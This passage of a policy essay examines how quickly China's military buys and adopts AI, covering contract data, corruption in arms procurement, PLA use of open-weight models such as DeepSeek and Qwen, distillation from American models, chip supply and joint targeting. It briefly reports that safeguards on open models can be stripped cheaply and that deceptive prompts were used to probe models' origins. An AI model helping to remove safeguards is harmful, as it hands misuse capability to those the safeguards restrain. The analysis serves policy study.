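The Party can direct part of this industry, namely the state conglomerates and the universities that a ministry oversees. The newer firms seem to take part mostly for the money. Thousands of organizations competed for contracts, many of them worth less than a modest flat in Beijing, and the PLA made an effort to reach these organizations. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, a second CSET study, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) note how openly the PLA described what it wanted, even for space and cyber operations, and think it did so to interest commercial vendors. A government that could simply assign the work would have less reason to publish its military's needs.

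It isn't clear that fusion policy brought in the newcomers, either. China's civilian technology sector grew enormously in the same years, and firms selling drones or image-recognition software might have sought PLA contracts regardless of the policy. McFaul and colleagues leave the question open.

A harder test of the premise is whether the Party could get a powerful new capability from a company that would rather keep it to itself. Anthropic assumes that it could, at least for an AI that finds software vulnerabilities. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, responded to Anthropic's paper two weeks later in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Ding grants that the assumption has some merit, because Chinese regulations on reporting vulnerabilities might oblige AI companies to share such discoveries with the government first. But Ding also cites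 a study that found the regulations vague about who has to report and how serious a flaw must be. According to the study, it was also doubtful that the responsible ministry could handle all the reports it was asking for.

In a crisis the Party could probably go much further. In *AI 2027*, it merges the country's AI researchers under a single company. The contract data don't rule that out, because they cover two years in which the government did nothing so drastic and so describe how the PLA gets technology in normal times. The premise is then roughly true, but the PLA's purchasing offices seldom seem to use the power it describes.

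The firms that sell to the PLA are also mostly separate from those that build the best models. McFaul and colleagues located the headquarters of 331 of the 338 repeat winners, and only five are in Zhejiang, where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based. This separation matters less because many Chinese models are free to download, so a contractor can build a military product on one without its developer's help or knowledge.

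### What a request, an award and a delivery prove

It is harder to establish whether these suppliers deliver usable products, because most of the public evidence covers only the stages before delivery. Probasco and colleagues studied requests for proposals, which come at the start of the process. They used keyword searches and a language model to gather more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years. The model translated each request into English, and the researchers read a large subset, checking the translations against the original Chinese. They concentrated on command, communications, cyber operations, surveillance and targeting, and left most robots and vehicles for later studies.

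Many of the requests are for decision-support systems, which collect information and suggest what a commander should do. All major militaries want these, but the PLA in particular hopes they will make up for weaknesses it sees in its own officers. One request is for a system that can control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another is for software that predicts how certain kinds of events will develop. The PLA also wants better ways to find American ships and submarines, counter American satellites, generate and detect deepfakes, and recognize people by the way they walk.

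A request of this kind shows that an office wants a product and thinks a supplier might be able to make it. It is also fairly good evidence that the office doesn't have the product yet. If the PLA requests an algorithm to detect submarines, for example, it is trying to solve that problem and probably hasn't solved it yet.

An award shows more, because the office has chosen a supplier and usually agreed on a price, but it doesn't show that the supplier can do the job. A delivery would show that the office received and accepted a product, though the product might then go unused. Even regular use by one unit would not mean that the whole force had adopted it.

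The two CSET studies cover requests and awards but not deliveries. The ratio of 2,857 awards to 9,000 requests, about a third, is a poor estimate of the share of PLA requests that lead to contracts, because a set of award notices is missing for the first four months of 2023 and neither study follows individual requests through to an award. The requests are also difficult for anyone else to trace, because they are no longer online and Probasco and colleagues do not cite individual ones due to their sensitivity.

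Other countries' forces can watch Tengden's drone fly, so there is unusually good evidence that a civilian-founded firm built a whole military system and that a PLA service used it. Software is much harder to observe. If a theatre command had bought an excellent targeting assistant in 2024 and used it every day since, the public record might contain only one notice with a vague title. It would contain the same notice if the software had never worked.

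There is some reason for doubt about the larger contracts. According to Probasco and colleagues, China's defence conglomerates have historically struggled to develop the technologies that intelligentization requires, which is why the PLA sought commercial suppliers. Yet the conglomerates still get most of the visible money. This isn't necessarily a mistake, since they may be better than a start-up at fitting a product into a warship, but it means that the PLA's most expensive AI projects depend largely on the organizations that fusion was supposed to supplement.

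### How quickly the PLA buys

The best evidence for speed is that most of the requests have small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign that the PLA is experimenting, building prototypes and revising them quickly. They think the United States should respond by reforming its purchasing and making more room for rapid experiments.

This approach has an advantage when AI is improving fast. An army that signs a three-year contract for an AI system may receive one built around a three-year-old model, while an army that buys a prototype every six months can drop failures without losing much money and start each new attempt with a newer model. Its officers also learn what to ask for, which may be more valuable than the prototypes.

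The PLA's AI purchases are also growing. McFaul and colleagues count 1,039 AI-related award notices published by the PLA from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of 20%, although they report it as 16%. The total value rose 12.5%, from $162.8 million to $183.2 million. Some American military writers see wider effects. Lee (2025), in *The Role of Military-Civil Fusion in PLA Strategy*, concludes that the policy has sped up the PLA's modernization.

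But a deadline of three to six months applies only to the supplier. It excludes the time an office spends getting its budget approved and writing the request, and it doesn't show whether the supplier finished on time. None of the requests is for a major weapons system, where state-owned companies are still protected from competition and newer firms face high barriers.

Faster purchasing would also shorten only part of the adoption delay. In the invented 34-month timetable from earlier, halving the eight months for purchase would cut the total to 30 months. That saving is useful, but 30 months is still much longer than Anthropic's "weeks, not years".

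Buying small systems from many suppliers may even lengthen the integration stage. In the CSET data, the 25 most successful organizations won only 23% of the contracts, and the rest went to many other suppliers. If hundreds of units each buy a small system from a different firm, someone will later have to make those systems exchange data. The PLA could avoid this problem by setting common standards first, but units would then have to wait for those standards before buying. The evidence that the PLA can experiment quickly is much better than the evidence that it can roll systems out quickly.

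### Corruption in military procurement

Corruption investigations have slowed China's purchases of conventional weapons, and this shows most clearly in the revenue of the companies that make them. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) ranks the world's 100 largest arms companies every year. In 2024 the eight Chinese companies on the list had combined arms revenue of $88.3 billion, 10% less than in 2023 (Scarazzato, Tian and colleagues, *The SIPRI Top 100 Arms-producing and Military Services Companies, 2024*, 2025). This was the largest fall of any country on the list, while the world total rose by 5.9%. Revenue fell at six of the eight companies. Allegations of corruption in procurement had delayed new purchases and led to reviews of existing contracts.

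Revenue fell most at NORINCO, the main producer of China's land weapons, where it dropped 31%. SIPRI's Nan Tian said major contracts had been postponed or cancelled, making it harder to know when new capabilities would appear. Leadership changes at NORINCO and at China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation (CASC), which makes missiles, led to government reviews and project delays, according to Arab News' *China’s military firms struggle as corruption purge bites, report says* (2025). Revenue at the aircraft maker AVIC fell by only 1.3%, but its deliveries of military aircraft also slowed.

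These events count against the idea that one-party rule makes procurement fast. The same power that lets the Party give orders to companies also lets it investigate anyone, and in 2024 its investigations delayed its own weapons. Officials who have watched colleagues go to prison might also take longer to sign contracts, although revenue figures can't confirm this.

The purge seems not to have disrupted the small AI contracts. NORINCO and CASC were both among the three state-owned companies that won the most AI-related awards, yet the number and value of those awards rose in the same year that arms revenue fell. Perhaps a $250,000 software contract attracts less bribery than a tank order, or less attention from investigators. Whatever the reason, the purge is better evidence of delays to the ships, aircraft and missiles that AI would have to control than of delays to AI itself.

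The disruption may also have been temporary. *The SIPRI Top 100 Arms-producing and Military Services Companies, 2025* (Lopes da Silva, 2026) puts the 2025 arms revenue of the 23 companies in Asia and Oceania at $146 billion, up 7%. Chinese companies accounted for about two-thirds of the regional total in 2024. *Doanh thu quốc phòng Trung Quốc hồi phục* (VnExpress, 2026), a Vietnamese news report on Chinese defence revenue, describes a recovery at the Chinese groups after the anti-corruption campaign. The higher revenue in 2025 suggests that money is reaching the companies again, but it doesn't show that they have caught up on late orders.

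Other analysts are more pessimistic about the industry. Rzeczpospolita's *Wydatki obronne rosną, a przychody firm spadają. Kłopoty chińskiej zbrojeniówki* (2026) summarizes a November 2026 analysis by Lucie Béraud-Sudreau and Meia Nouwens of the International Institute for Strategic Studies. China's defence spending grew by 32% in real terms over five years, but revenue fell at four of its seven big state-owned arms groups. The article attributes the fall to the purges and to the army forcing the companies to accept lower prices.

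That second cause makes it harder to infer delays from revenue, because a supplier's income can fall when the army pays less for each missile, even if it receives just as many. The revenue estimates are also rough. SIPRI put AVIC's arms revenue at $20.3 billion for 2024, while the Defense News ranking for 2025, which the Polish article cites, has $32.2 billion. One year's growth is unlikely to explain the difference. The reports of postponed contracts and late aircraft are therefore stronger evidence of delays than the 10% fall in revenue.

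### Whether the United States can match it

American procurement of large weapons is so slow that almost any rival looks good by comparison. Scarazzato and colleagues note that the 110 F-35 fighters Lockheed Martin delivered in 2024 were an average of 238 days late, mostly because of trouble integrating hardware and software upgrades. The first of a new class of American missile submarines was at least 16 months behind schedule. A new land-based nuclear missile had gone 81% over its original budget, and the Pentagon continued the program because it had no alternative.

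But these delays don't show that the United States is worse than China at buying AI. A comparison of the F-35 with a Chinese contract for translation software sets the hardest kind of purchase in one country against the easiest in the other. Both countries have had serious delays with large weapons, for different reasons, and both have brought in new suppliers for AI. The new American suppliers are growing very fast. According to SIPRI's *Global arms industry revenues reach record high* (2026), the two companies with the fastest growth in arms revenue in 2025 were Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons and grew by 115%, and Palantir, which makes data-analysis software and grew by 67%. Both entered the list of the world's 100 largest arms companies for the first time.

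No nontraditional vendor in the CSET data is nearly that large. iFlytek Digital's 20 contracts would total about $3.4 million over two years if they were of average size for such firms. Its secret contracts, if it has any, could be worth many times more, so the comparison isn't conclusive. Still, the visible evidence doesn't support the idea that only an authoritarian state can get civilian technology companies to work with its military.

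Ding goes further and argues that China "lags significantly behind the U.S." in civil-military integration, despite the official attention to fusion. Ding's paper, which was forthcoming in Security Studies when ChinAI quoted it, measures through four channels how efficiently a country uses the same technologies, facilities and people for both military and industrial purposes.

Ding's newsletter supports this with the example of cloud computing, in which companies rent computing power over the internet. China has strong providers such as Alibaba Cloud, but Chinese businesses use the cloud at half the American rate. This is a useful precedent for AI, since a country can have strong suppliers and still be slow to use what they sell. Ding also thinks the US military probably leads the world in using private technology firms to adopt the cloud.

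The four-channel result directly challenges the claim that China's system has an advantage, but the newsletter reports it in one sentence without the scores for each channel, so the size and source of the lag are unclear. The result also measures efficiency, and Amodei's claim doesn't require China to be efficient. A government that pays ten teams to build the same drone software, instead of two, may waste a lot of money and still get a working version first. Ding's finding is therefore strong evidence against the view that military-civil fusion runs smoothly, but weaker evidence against the view that China could win by spending more.

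Anthropic's own evidence also weakens the case for authoritarian speed. Ding points out that the company supports its claim about fielding new AI in weeks by citing a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where militaries now develop and test technology in weeks. Ding considers the role of AI in Ukrainian and Russian drones overhyped. But even if the example is sound, one of the two armies belongs to a democracy, which suggests that fighting a war makes armies adopt technology quickly under any kind of government. A scenario in which Washington and Beijing both come to believe they are in a race for survival should therefore shorten the American delay as well as the Chinese one.

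## How the Chinese military buys and uses DeepSeek, Qwen and other models

The CSET contract data end in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1. Since then, PLA units have repeatedly requested language models. The superhuman AIs in scenarios like *AI 2027* are developed from language models, so if PLA units already adopt each new model within weeks, they might do the same with a far better one.

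### Why open-weight models shorten the path

DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes Qwen), Zhipu (GLM) and Moonshot AI (Kimi) have released open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on their own computers. A closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, stays on servers that the developer controls, and customers send their questions over the internet. An army can't safely send secrets that way, and the developer can refuse to serve the army, monitor how it uses the model or cut it off.

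A contractor can download an open-weight model, copy it onto a disk and install it on servers inside a closed military network. The contractor can then fine-tune it (train it a little further) on military texts, or let it search a store of military documents. The developer doesn't have to agree, or even know. Removing a model's safeguards is also cheap. It costs a few thousand dollars of compute for a recent Zhipu model, according to *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a November 2026 report by the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China.

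Licences are a weak obstacle to military use. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future, describes how researchers from the PLA's Academy of Military Science and two civilian universities adapted Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, for military intelligence work. Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* explains that Meta's terms forbid military use, but that the company has few ways to enforce them once a model is public.

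Downloading a model mainly speeds up transfer, the first of the four stages of adoption. In the invented 34-month timetable, transfer took two months, so removing it would still leave 32. A downloaded model also goes out of date. Someone has to carry each new version onto the closed network and test it there, and between versions the model lacks information about recent events unless other systems supply it. An article in the PLA's official newspaper warned in August 2024 that large models cannot replace up-to-date intelligence.

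### What PLA units have asked for

Procurement notices are the best evidence of what the PLA wants from these models, and the two House committees collected some of the most recent ones. The Indian news agency IANS summarized them in *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026):

- In October 2024 the military wanted Zhipu's GLM models on an office network, where it could adapt them for local use.
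- In January 2026 it sought servers for an "intelligent command information system", on which developers could work with both Qwen and DeepSeek.
- In May 2026 it asked for comments on a project to run DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax models on an internal network with no internet access. The models would help to write software and build agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks.
- On 2 July 2026 it asked for DeepSeek or Qwen to help draft medical records, check them and support clinical decisions.
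- On 10 July 2026 it named DeepSeek for a cyber range, a training environment where personnel practise attacks on computer systems.

The 2026 requests are more ambitious than the 2024 one, but five notices are too few to establish a trend. The notices also describe early steps. The January servers were for development work, so that command system was probably unfinished, and a unit usually requests comments before it invites bids. The committees did not identify any live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek.

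The May project could matter more than its modest status suggests, because its planners asked for four model families on one network and so treat models as interchangeable. A unit that builds its software this way can switch to a better model without redoing the rest, and it doesn't depend on any single company to keep releasing models.

The committees also reported that people associated with a cyber intelligence bureau of the PLA had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company. Nobody has said what the visitors discussed, and outsiders couldn't tell a sales meeting from a joint project. But the military seems to have a contact at Zhipu whom it could ask for help, for instance with a model that the company hasn't released.

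Three overlapping counts cover 2025. Haver found more than 150 references to DeepSeek in the procurement records of the PLA and the defence industry by late May, though this total counts some documents more than once. In October, *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) reported dozens of separate PLA documents from the previous six months. (Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation is not the Cheung who wrote about national strategic integration.) A Reuters investigation published the same month drew on hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records, and Reuters had itself seen a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated the use of DeepSeek.

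Dozens of documents is a lot for a model less than a year old, but not for an army of about two million people. Cheung and Lau count around 25,000 notices a day on the PLA's procurement platform. Private firms won most of the contracts for DeepSeek tools, which fits the CSET finding that the PLA looks beyond its traditional suppliers for AI. Cheung and Lau suggest that private firms may respond faster than state-owned ones when technology changes.

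Suppliers and researchers make much bigger claims than the buyers do. In February 2025, a month after R1 came out, NORINCO unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek and could drive itself at 50 kilometres per hour. A month is too short to design a vehicle, so the company must have added DeepSeek to one that was nearly finished, and it is unclear how much of the driving the language model does. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-based planning system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify that figure, which doesn't measure the quality of the assessments.

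### Intelligence work

Military intelligence is a natural first use for language models, because analysts spend much of their time reading, translating and summarizing. Haver examined this use most closely, by searching procurement records, patents, journal articles and the websites of Chinese contractors.

Haver found hundreds of likely references to generative AI in procurement records, mostly from late 2023 onwards. Only three were likely cases of the PLA or the defence industry buying or seeking it for intelligence work. Another fifteen were plausible, but the documents gave too little detail to be sure. In one of the three likely cases, a buyer that was probably part of the PLA invited bids in November 2024 for a system to monitor the internet for early signs of infectious disease. The bidding results appeared in December, which is fast for military procurement, but the record ends there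 and doesn't show whether the system worked.

The models reach the PLA through contractors such as DataExa and TRS. DataExa announced a "military large model" in 2023 and claims that it has more than 70 military uses. The company's intelligence chatbot uses ChatGLM, an open model from Zhipu and Tsinghua University. TRS, an older data company, launched its own large model in June 2023 and later rebuilt it on a DeepSeek model. It lists "multiple defense departments" and two PLA universities among the customers for the version that analyses public information. In March 2025, TRS announced that it had added R1. Both firms already had products that they could update with newer models, and TRS already had military customers.

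A customer list is better evidence than a tender because it implies that somebody received the product. But the list comes from the seller, and Haver warns that companies selling these tools have reason to exaggerate how well they work. Patents are weaker evidence because an inventor can patent a system that nobody builds. For example, a NORINCO research institute filed a patent in 2024 for a military language model that would learn from public sources, human informants, intercepted signals, satellite images and technical intelligence, and assist with every step of intelligence work. Its developers would first have to bring all that material together, which is an old problem for intelligence services that language models don't solve.

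Secrecy also makes it harder for the PLA to train models. Researchers at the Academy of Military Science complained in 2023 that they had too little text for training models on defence technology, partly because state secrets are difficult to use. A model trained on secret documents can reproduce them for a user who shouldn't see them. The PLA therefore has to choose between a safer model that contains little information about the military's own affairs and a more useful one that it can give to few people.

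Haver concludes that the PLA has probably taken first steps, but that the extent and value of its use remain unclear. The results could range from large improvements to serious intelligence failures, depending on whether its experiments go well and whether it judges them honestly. If the PLA misjudges them, buying quickly could lead it to rely on a bad system sooner.

### Distillation from American models

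Distillation means training a small model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. Researchers send the teacher thousands of questions, collect the answers and train the student to produce similar ones. If the teacher's outputs include step-by-step reasoning, the student can learn to imitate that too. The practice is common and usually legitimate, but American AI companies prohibit customers from using it to build competing models.

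Six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, have extracted billions of tokens (pieces of text) from American models for distillation since at least late 2024, according to a September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI. The American agencies believe this has considerably shortened the companies' development time. Moonshot denies having used distillation to build its Kimi K3 model. If the agencies are right, a PLA unit that downloads one of these companies' models also benefits from the work of American laboratories.

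Military researchers instead use the technique to fit useful abilities into models that can run on their own hardware. Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) draws on more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Sunny Cheung had analysed over 60 of the papers, and Reuters found about two dozen more cases with military links.

Researchers at PLA Unit 96941 wanted an AI that could summarize software code, but considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of code, then used those summaries to train a Chinese model that would run entirely inside military networks. Cheung (2026) reports in *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* that the Chinese model's summaries were about as accurate, complete and concise as GPT-3.5's. Other researchers shrank an image-processing model so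 that a drone could analyse video after losing its communications, and ran a target-recognition model on tactical hardware in a simulated naval operation.

These papers show that Chinese military researchers are competent and can work around closed networks, at least for narrow tasks. They don't show that a combat unit uses the results. They are also dated by the time they are published. The code-summary paper appeared in 2025, when GPT-3.5 was more than two years old. Cheung points out that publication adds one or two years, so the papers set only a minimum for what the PLA can do today.

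A test by a team led from the Chinese Academy of Sciences provides weaker evidence about the models themselves. The team used deceptive prompts to draw out signs of where several Chinese models came from. Answers from Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified it as Claude, and answers from DeepSeek-V3 named OpenAI as its maker. Distillation would explain these answers, but so would ordinary training on web pages containing chatbot conversations. Cheung takes the test as corroboration, yet describes distillation as important but not decisive in China's AI industry.

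Distillation is limited as a route to superhuman AI because it requires access to the model being distilled. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain uses its best models internally before the public sees them, so DeepCent could not distil them by posing as a customer. China's spies have to steal the weights instead.

### From release to use: a timeline for DeepSeek

DeepSeek is the best-documented case of a model reaching the PLA, and one of the few with an announced use. In March 2025, according to The Independent, the general hospital of the PLA's Central Theatre Command said it had authorized R1-70B, a version of DeepSeek's R1, to suggest treatment plans to doctors. The hospital kept all the data on its own servers. The South China Morning Post reported other non-combat uses on 23 March, according to *China’s Military Reportedly Deploys DeepSeek AI for Non-Combat Duties* (2025), a brief from FDD, a Washington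 think tank. CSET researcher Sam Bresnick described hospitals and training programmes as a "controlled environment for experimentation".

The hospital's choice also shows how little a licence matters. DeepSeek released only one 70-billion-parameter version of R1, which it distilled by training Meta's Llama on R1's outputs. The PLA's first announced use of DeepSeek therefore probably relies on an American model whose terms forbid military use.

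| Date | Event | Kind of evidence | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | DeepSeek releases V3 | Public release | Haver |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | Public release | Haver |
| February 2025 | First PLA or defence-industry procurement document that names DeepSeek | Request or purchase | Haver |
| February 2025 | NORINCO unveils the P60 vehicle | Maker's claim | Reuters |
| March 2025 | A military hospital authorizes R1-70B | Announced non-combat use | The Independent |
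| January 2026 | PLA seeks servers to develop a command system with DeepSeek and Qwen | Request | IANS |
| July 2026 | PLA names DeepSeek for a cyber training range | Request | IANS |
| November 2026 | House committees identify no live operation with DeepSeek | No confirmed combat use | IANS |

The first procurement document appeared about a month after R1's release, and the hospital made its announcement about two months after the release. By November 2026, 22 months after the release, nobody had publicly confirmed that the PLA had used DeepSeek in an operation.

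That silence could mean that nothing has happened or that the PLA has kept what happened secret. The notices show that in January 2026, a year after R1's release, the office behind the command system was still seeking servers for development. The adoption delay for that office and that purpose is therefore almost certainly longer than a year. Another command might have moved faster, and the office might have been replacing an older system, so this single observation can't serve as an estimate for the whole PLA.

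Admiral Samuel Paparo, who heads US forces in the Pacific, told senators in April 2026 that the Chinese military was already using AI to increase its combat power, and mentioned targeting and data analysis, according to The Washington Times (2026). He may well have classified evidence. But "AI" includes image-recognition software that armies have used for years, so his remark doesn't show whether or when Chinese forces began using DeepSeek or any other language model for this work.

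The short first interval may also be specific to DeepSeek. Alibaba began releasing open Qwen models in 2023, but Reuters saw only one PLA tender that mentioned Qwen, compared with a dozen for DeepSeek. R1 was a national sensation, and officials all over China wanted to be seen using it. The PLA may have asked for it so quickly for the same reason. It could take longer to ask for a new model that is slightly better but much less famous, though the notices from 2026 suggest that buyers now routinely consider several model families.

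### Enough chips for an office, perhaps not for an army

Running a model takes expensive computers, even though the model itself may be free to download. Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company, has won defence contracts worth tens of millions of renminbi, or at least a few million dollars, for AI hardware built mainly on Huawei's chips. By comparison, the average contract for a nontraditional vendor in the CSET data was about $170,000. Even Chinese local governments, which have no closed battlefield networks, ran short of computing infrastructure and energy when they rushed to adopt DeepSeek in early 2025, according to Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments*.

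The full version of R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up 671 gigabytes when stored at one byte each. A common version of Huawei's Ascend chip has 64 gigabytes of memory, so the parameters alone need 11 chips. An engineer would probably use two servers of eight chips each to leave enough memory to run the model. R1-70B fits on two of these chips, which may be why a hospital chose it.

If 1,000 military units each ran the full model on 16 chips, the PLA would need 16,000 chips, far fewer than the millions that Amodei expected training superhuman AI to require. If a superhuman model needed ten times as much hardware per copy, and each unit wanted ten copies working at once as agents, the PLA would need 1.6 million chips. These multipliers are invented, and distillation or better software could reduce them a lot. But an army with plenty of compute for today's chatbots could still have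 far too little for the AI in the scenarios.

Drones and ships can't carry a rack of servers and may lose contact with one. Researchers at the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy considered R1 too large for small autonomous platforms and recommended V3 as a more compact alternative, according to Cheung and Lau. But DeepSeek built R1 on V3 and the two have the same number of parameters, so the researchers may have meant one of the small distilled versions. Defence institutes also found that DeepSeek's response times fluctuated and that its results were hard to reproduce when the network was under stress.

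Chinese military researchers still rely heavily on American chip designs. Reuters reviewed patent applications from the previous two years by the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and the Seven Sons universities, and found 35 that mentioned Nvidia's A100 chip, which the United States banned from export to China in September 2022, and 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend. A PLA Rocket Force university filed another patent that relied on the A100 as late as June 2025. The documents do not show when the hardware left the United States, so the researchers may have used chips bought before the ban.

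Patents mostly reflect the hardware that laboratories already had, and units may be receiving different equipment. Cheung told Reuters that in 2025 the PLA made more use of contractors who claim to use only Chinese hardware, though Reuters could not confirm this. An Nvidia spokesman said China had more than enough domestic chips for all its military applications. Nvidia has an interest in saying this because it wants to sell chips to China, but the claim is plausible for present uses. Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao, who leads a research centre at the National University of Defense Technology, said in 2024 that American restrictions had affected its AI research "to some degree".

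Much larger uses would depend mainly on how many good chips Huawei and its manufacturing partners can produce, which outsiders don't know precisely. A report on chips by the House Select Committee on China concludes that China cannot make advanced AI chips at the scale, yield or sophistication it needs, and partly depends on computing power rented abroad. Renting abroad can help a company train a model, but the PLA could hardly run secret work on a foreign company's servers. It would need domestic or smuggled chips, which Chinese laboratories also want.

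### A few months behind, while the models stay open

A military that depends on Chinese open-weight models also inherits their lag behind American ones. In testimony to the House Select Committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood presented it as the general view that China's best AI was about seven months behind America's. The two House committees argue that the assumption of a safe six-month lead no longer holds in cybersecurity. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

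Five months is only slightly less than six, so the example doesn't show that the lead has collapsed. It is more worrying as evidence about access, because Anthropic could choose who used Mythos Preview, while a PLA cyber unit could download Zhipu's model the day it came out.

The PLA's contractors can freely download the best Chinese models only as long as developers keep releasing them. Alibaba already keeps some models closed, including Qwen-Max, and some Chinese licences now require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The PLA could still use them under such a restriction, but its contractors could no longer download them on their own. Developers would have to hand over the weights and perhaps help install them. The Party could probably compel this, especially in a crisis,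 but a few companies would then have to do work for the whole military that hundreds of contractors could otherwise do themselves.

Closed models would also make the PLA's use of AI harder to track. When a procurement notice names an open model, outsiders can download that model and test it. If a laboratory supplies a secret model directly to the military, there may be no public release date from which to measure how long adoption took.

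### Whether buying today's models predicts the use of superhuman ones

There is a reasonable case that the PLA's small purchases since 2024 will help it adopt better models quickly, even if the current tools are mediocre. TRS put R1 into an existing product within about two months. A unit that already has servers, a contractor, a document store and staff who know how to question a model could replace R1 with something far better just as quickly. The May 2026 project for agents on an internal network would go further, since the PLA could then use AI to write the software that connects its next AI.

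But the new model would at first do the old model's job. A superhuman AI that replaced R1 in the hospital would give doctors excellent treatment suggestions, and one that replaced a summarizer would give analysts excellent summaries. The scenarios give AI much larger roles. In CFG's "Arms race", AI runs most of the command structure, and in the race ending of *AI 2027* it directs the design and production of new weapons. Nothing in the public record shows a Chinese unit giving a language model comparable authority, so most of that change would remain to be made even if units replaced their models quickly. PLA researchers' worries about false output, such as overly aggressive choices of target, may also make commanders slow to give today's models more important work.

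Better evidence would come from what units do after the first purchase. A unit that relies on a system eventually pays to maintain it, trains new staff on it and asks for more capacity, all of which can produce further notices. A growing number of renewals and expansions for the same DeepSeek system would suggest routine use, while steady first-time requests would look more like experimentation. The published counts don't separate renewals and expansions from first-time requests. They support a short delay for obtaining a new open-weight model and trying it in a hospital, office or training centre, but they provide almost no measure of the delay before the model is used in operations across the services.

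## Weaknesses in joint operations and what they mean for AI

Integrating AI into joint operations is the third of the four stages of adoption. It requires far more than adoption within a single institution, because each service holds part of the information and controls part of the force. A military hospital, for example, can install a language model with servers, a contractor and its own patient records. Chinese military writers themselves describe many of the obstacles to joint integration.

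### Following one target from satellite to missile

Suppose an American destroyer is sailing east of Taiwan during a war, and the PLA wants to hit it with a missile from the mainland. An Aerospace Force satellite photographs the sea, and a model like the ship-spotter from Hangzhou finds the destroyer in the image. The position goes to the Eastern Theatre Command over networks that the Information Support Force oversees. The command's joint staff compares the position with reports from naval patrols and air force radar planes, decides whether the ship is worth a missile and chooses a unit. A Rocket Force brigade then enters the coordinates and fires.

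The destroyer keeps moving all this time, covering almost a kilometre a minute at 30 knots. In an invented example, analysing the image takes 20 minutes, passing on the position 10, the staff's decision 15 and the launch 5. After 50 minutes, the ship could be up to 46 kilometres from where the satellite saw it. If AI cuts the analysis to one minute and nothing else changes, the total is 31 minutes and the distance up to 29 kilometres. If AI also cuts the other three steps to a total of five minutes, the whole process takes six minutes and the ship moves less than six kilometres. Leaving aside its flight time, a missile that can search ten kilometres around its aiming point would probably miss in the first two cases and find the ship in the third. An excellent image model is therefore of limited use here until the other steps speed up too.

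PLA writers want AI in the whole chain. Wang and colleagues quote two authors from an air defence brigade of the Eastern Theatre Command, who proposed an "order-dispatch" model of targeting in January 2025. Headquarters would publish a live list of targets, and software would compare the available weapons and assign one to each target, much as a taxi app matches drivers with passengers.

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), a CSET study, examined what Chinese defence experts wrote between 2020 and 2022 about the sensors and training data that image models need. Some wrote that it was difficult to detect ships at sea, or to tell warships from civilian vessels in crowded waters. They also worried about training data, because China has no recent combat experience and its exercises lack the scale and intensity of a war. A model trained only on ships sailing predictably through exercises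 could fail against a crew that uses decoys and jamming. Even a war might not supply clean data, since enemy deception makes it hard to label what the sensors recorded.

**Sharing the position.** Suppose the satellite system reports a destroyer's latitude and longitude at a given time, while a patrol ship reports the same destroyer's bearing and distance from the ship's own moving position. Unless software can convert both reports into a common format, the joint staff may count one destroyer as two. Experts at the Dalian Naval Academy complained that some military data was still on paper and that units seldom digitized it. Other experts cited in Bresnick's study wrote that developers were building systems in "scattered and chaotic conditions", without common standards, and that the PLA had trouble combining data from radar, cameras and sonar.

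The data also needs a working network. Some of the Chinese experts described data links that were old, expensive and fragile, and said that sensor data often stayed on the aircraft or vessel that collected it because nobody could transmit it in real time. War would make these problems worse. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a report for the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that the United States attack PLA networks in wartime with jamming, cyberattacks and long-range weapons, partly to set headquarters and units at odds. An AI system that performs well in an exercise with an intact network could lose most of its data on the first day of a war.

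**Deciding at the joint staff.** The PLA uses the phrase "five incapables" for things its officers often struggle to do. According to Wang and colleagues, these are judging a situation independently, understanding what higher authorities intend, making their own operational decisions, deploying forces and handling the unexpected. Political control is one cause of this weak initiative.

The PLA hopes decision-support systems will make up for these weaknesses, but an officer who struggles to assess a battle may also struggle to spot errors in the software's assessment. Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College argues that because AI can't take responsibility, its users have to ask suitable questions, understand its limits and settle who is accountable. PLA researchers have proposed standard courses and a library of worked examples. Some also want to lend personnel to large civilian projects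 that use AI, so they can bring back experience.

The destroyer is a dynamic target, meaning one that planners couldn't list before the war. Jones and colleagues expect that the PLA could have serious trouble identifying and hitting such targets quickly, and then assessing the damage. The assessment requires data from another sensor, which must also pass through the network. Without this assessment, the brigade doesn't know whether to fire again.

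Engineers also have to test all of this together. Bresnick cites several Chinese writers who insist on testing each part and then the combination, since a drone that flies well alone may behave differently in a swarm, as may an image model given unfamiliar data from another service. Some of these tests could have to be repeated for every new version of a model, so a force that frequently replaces its models needs a quick way to run them.

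### How much the self-criticism proves

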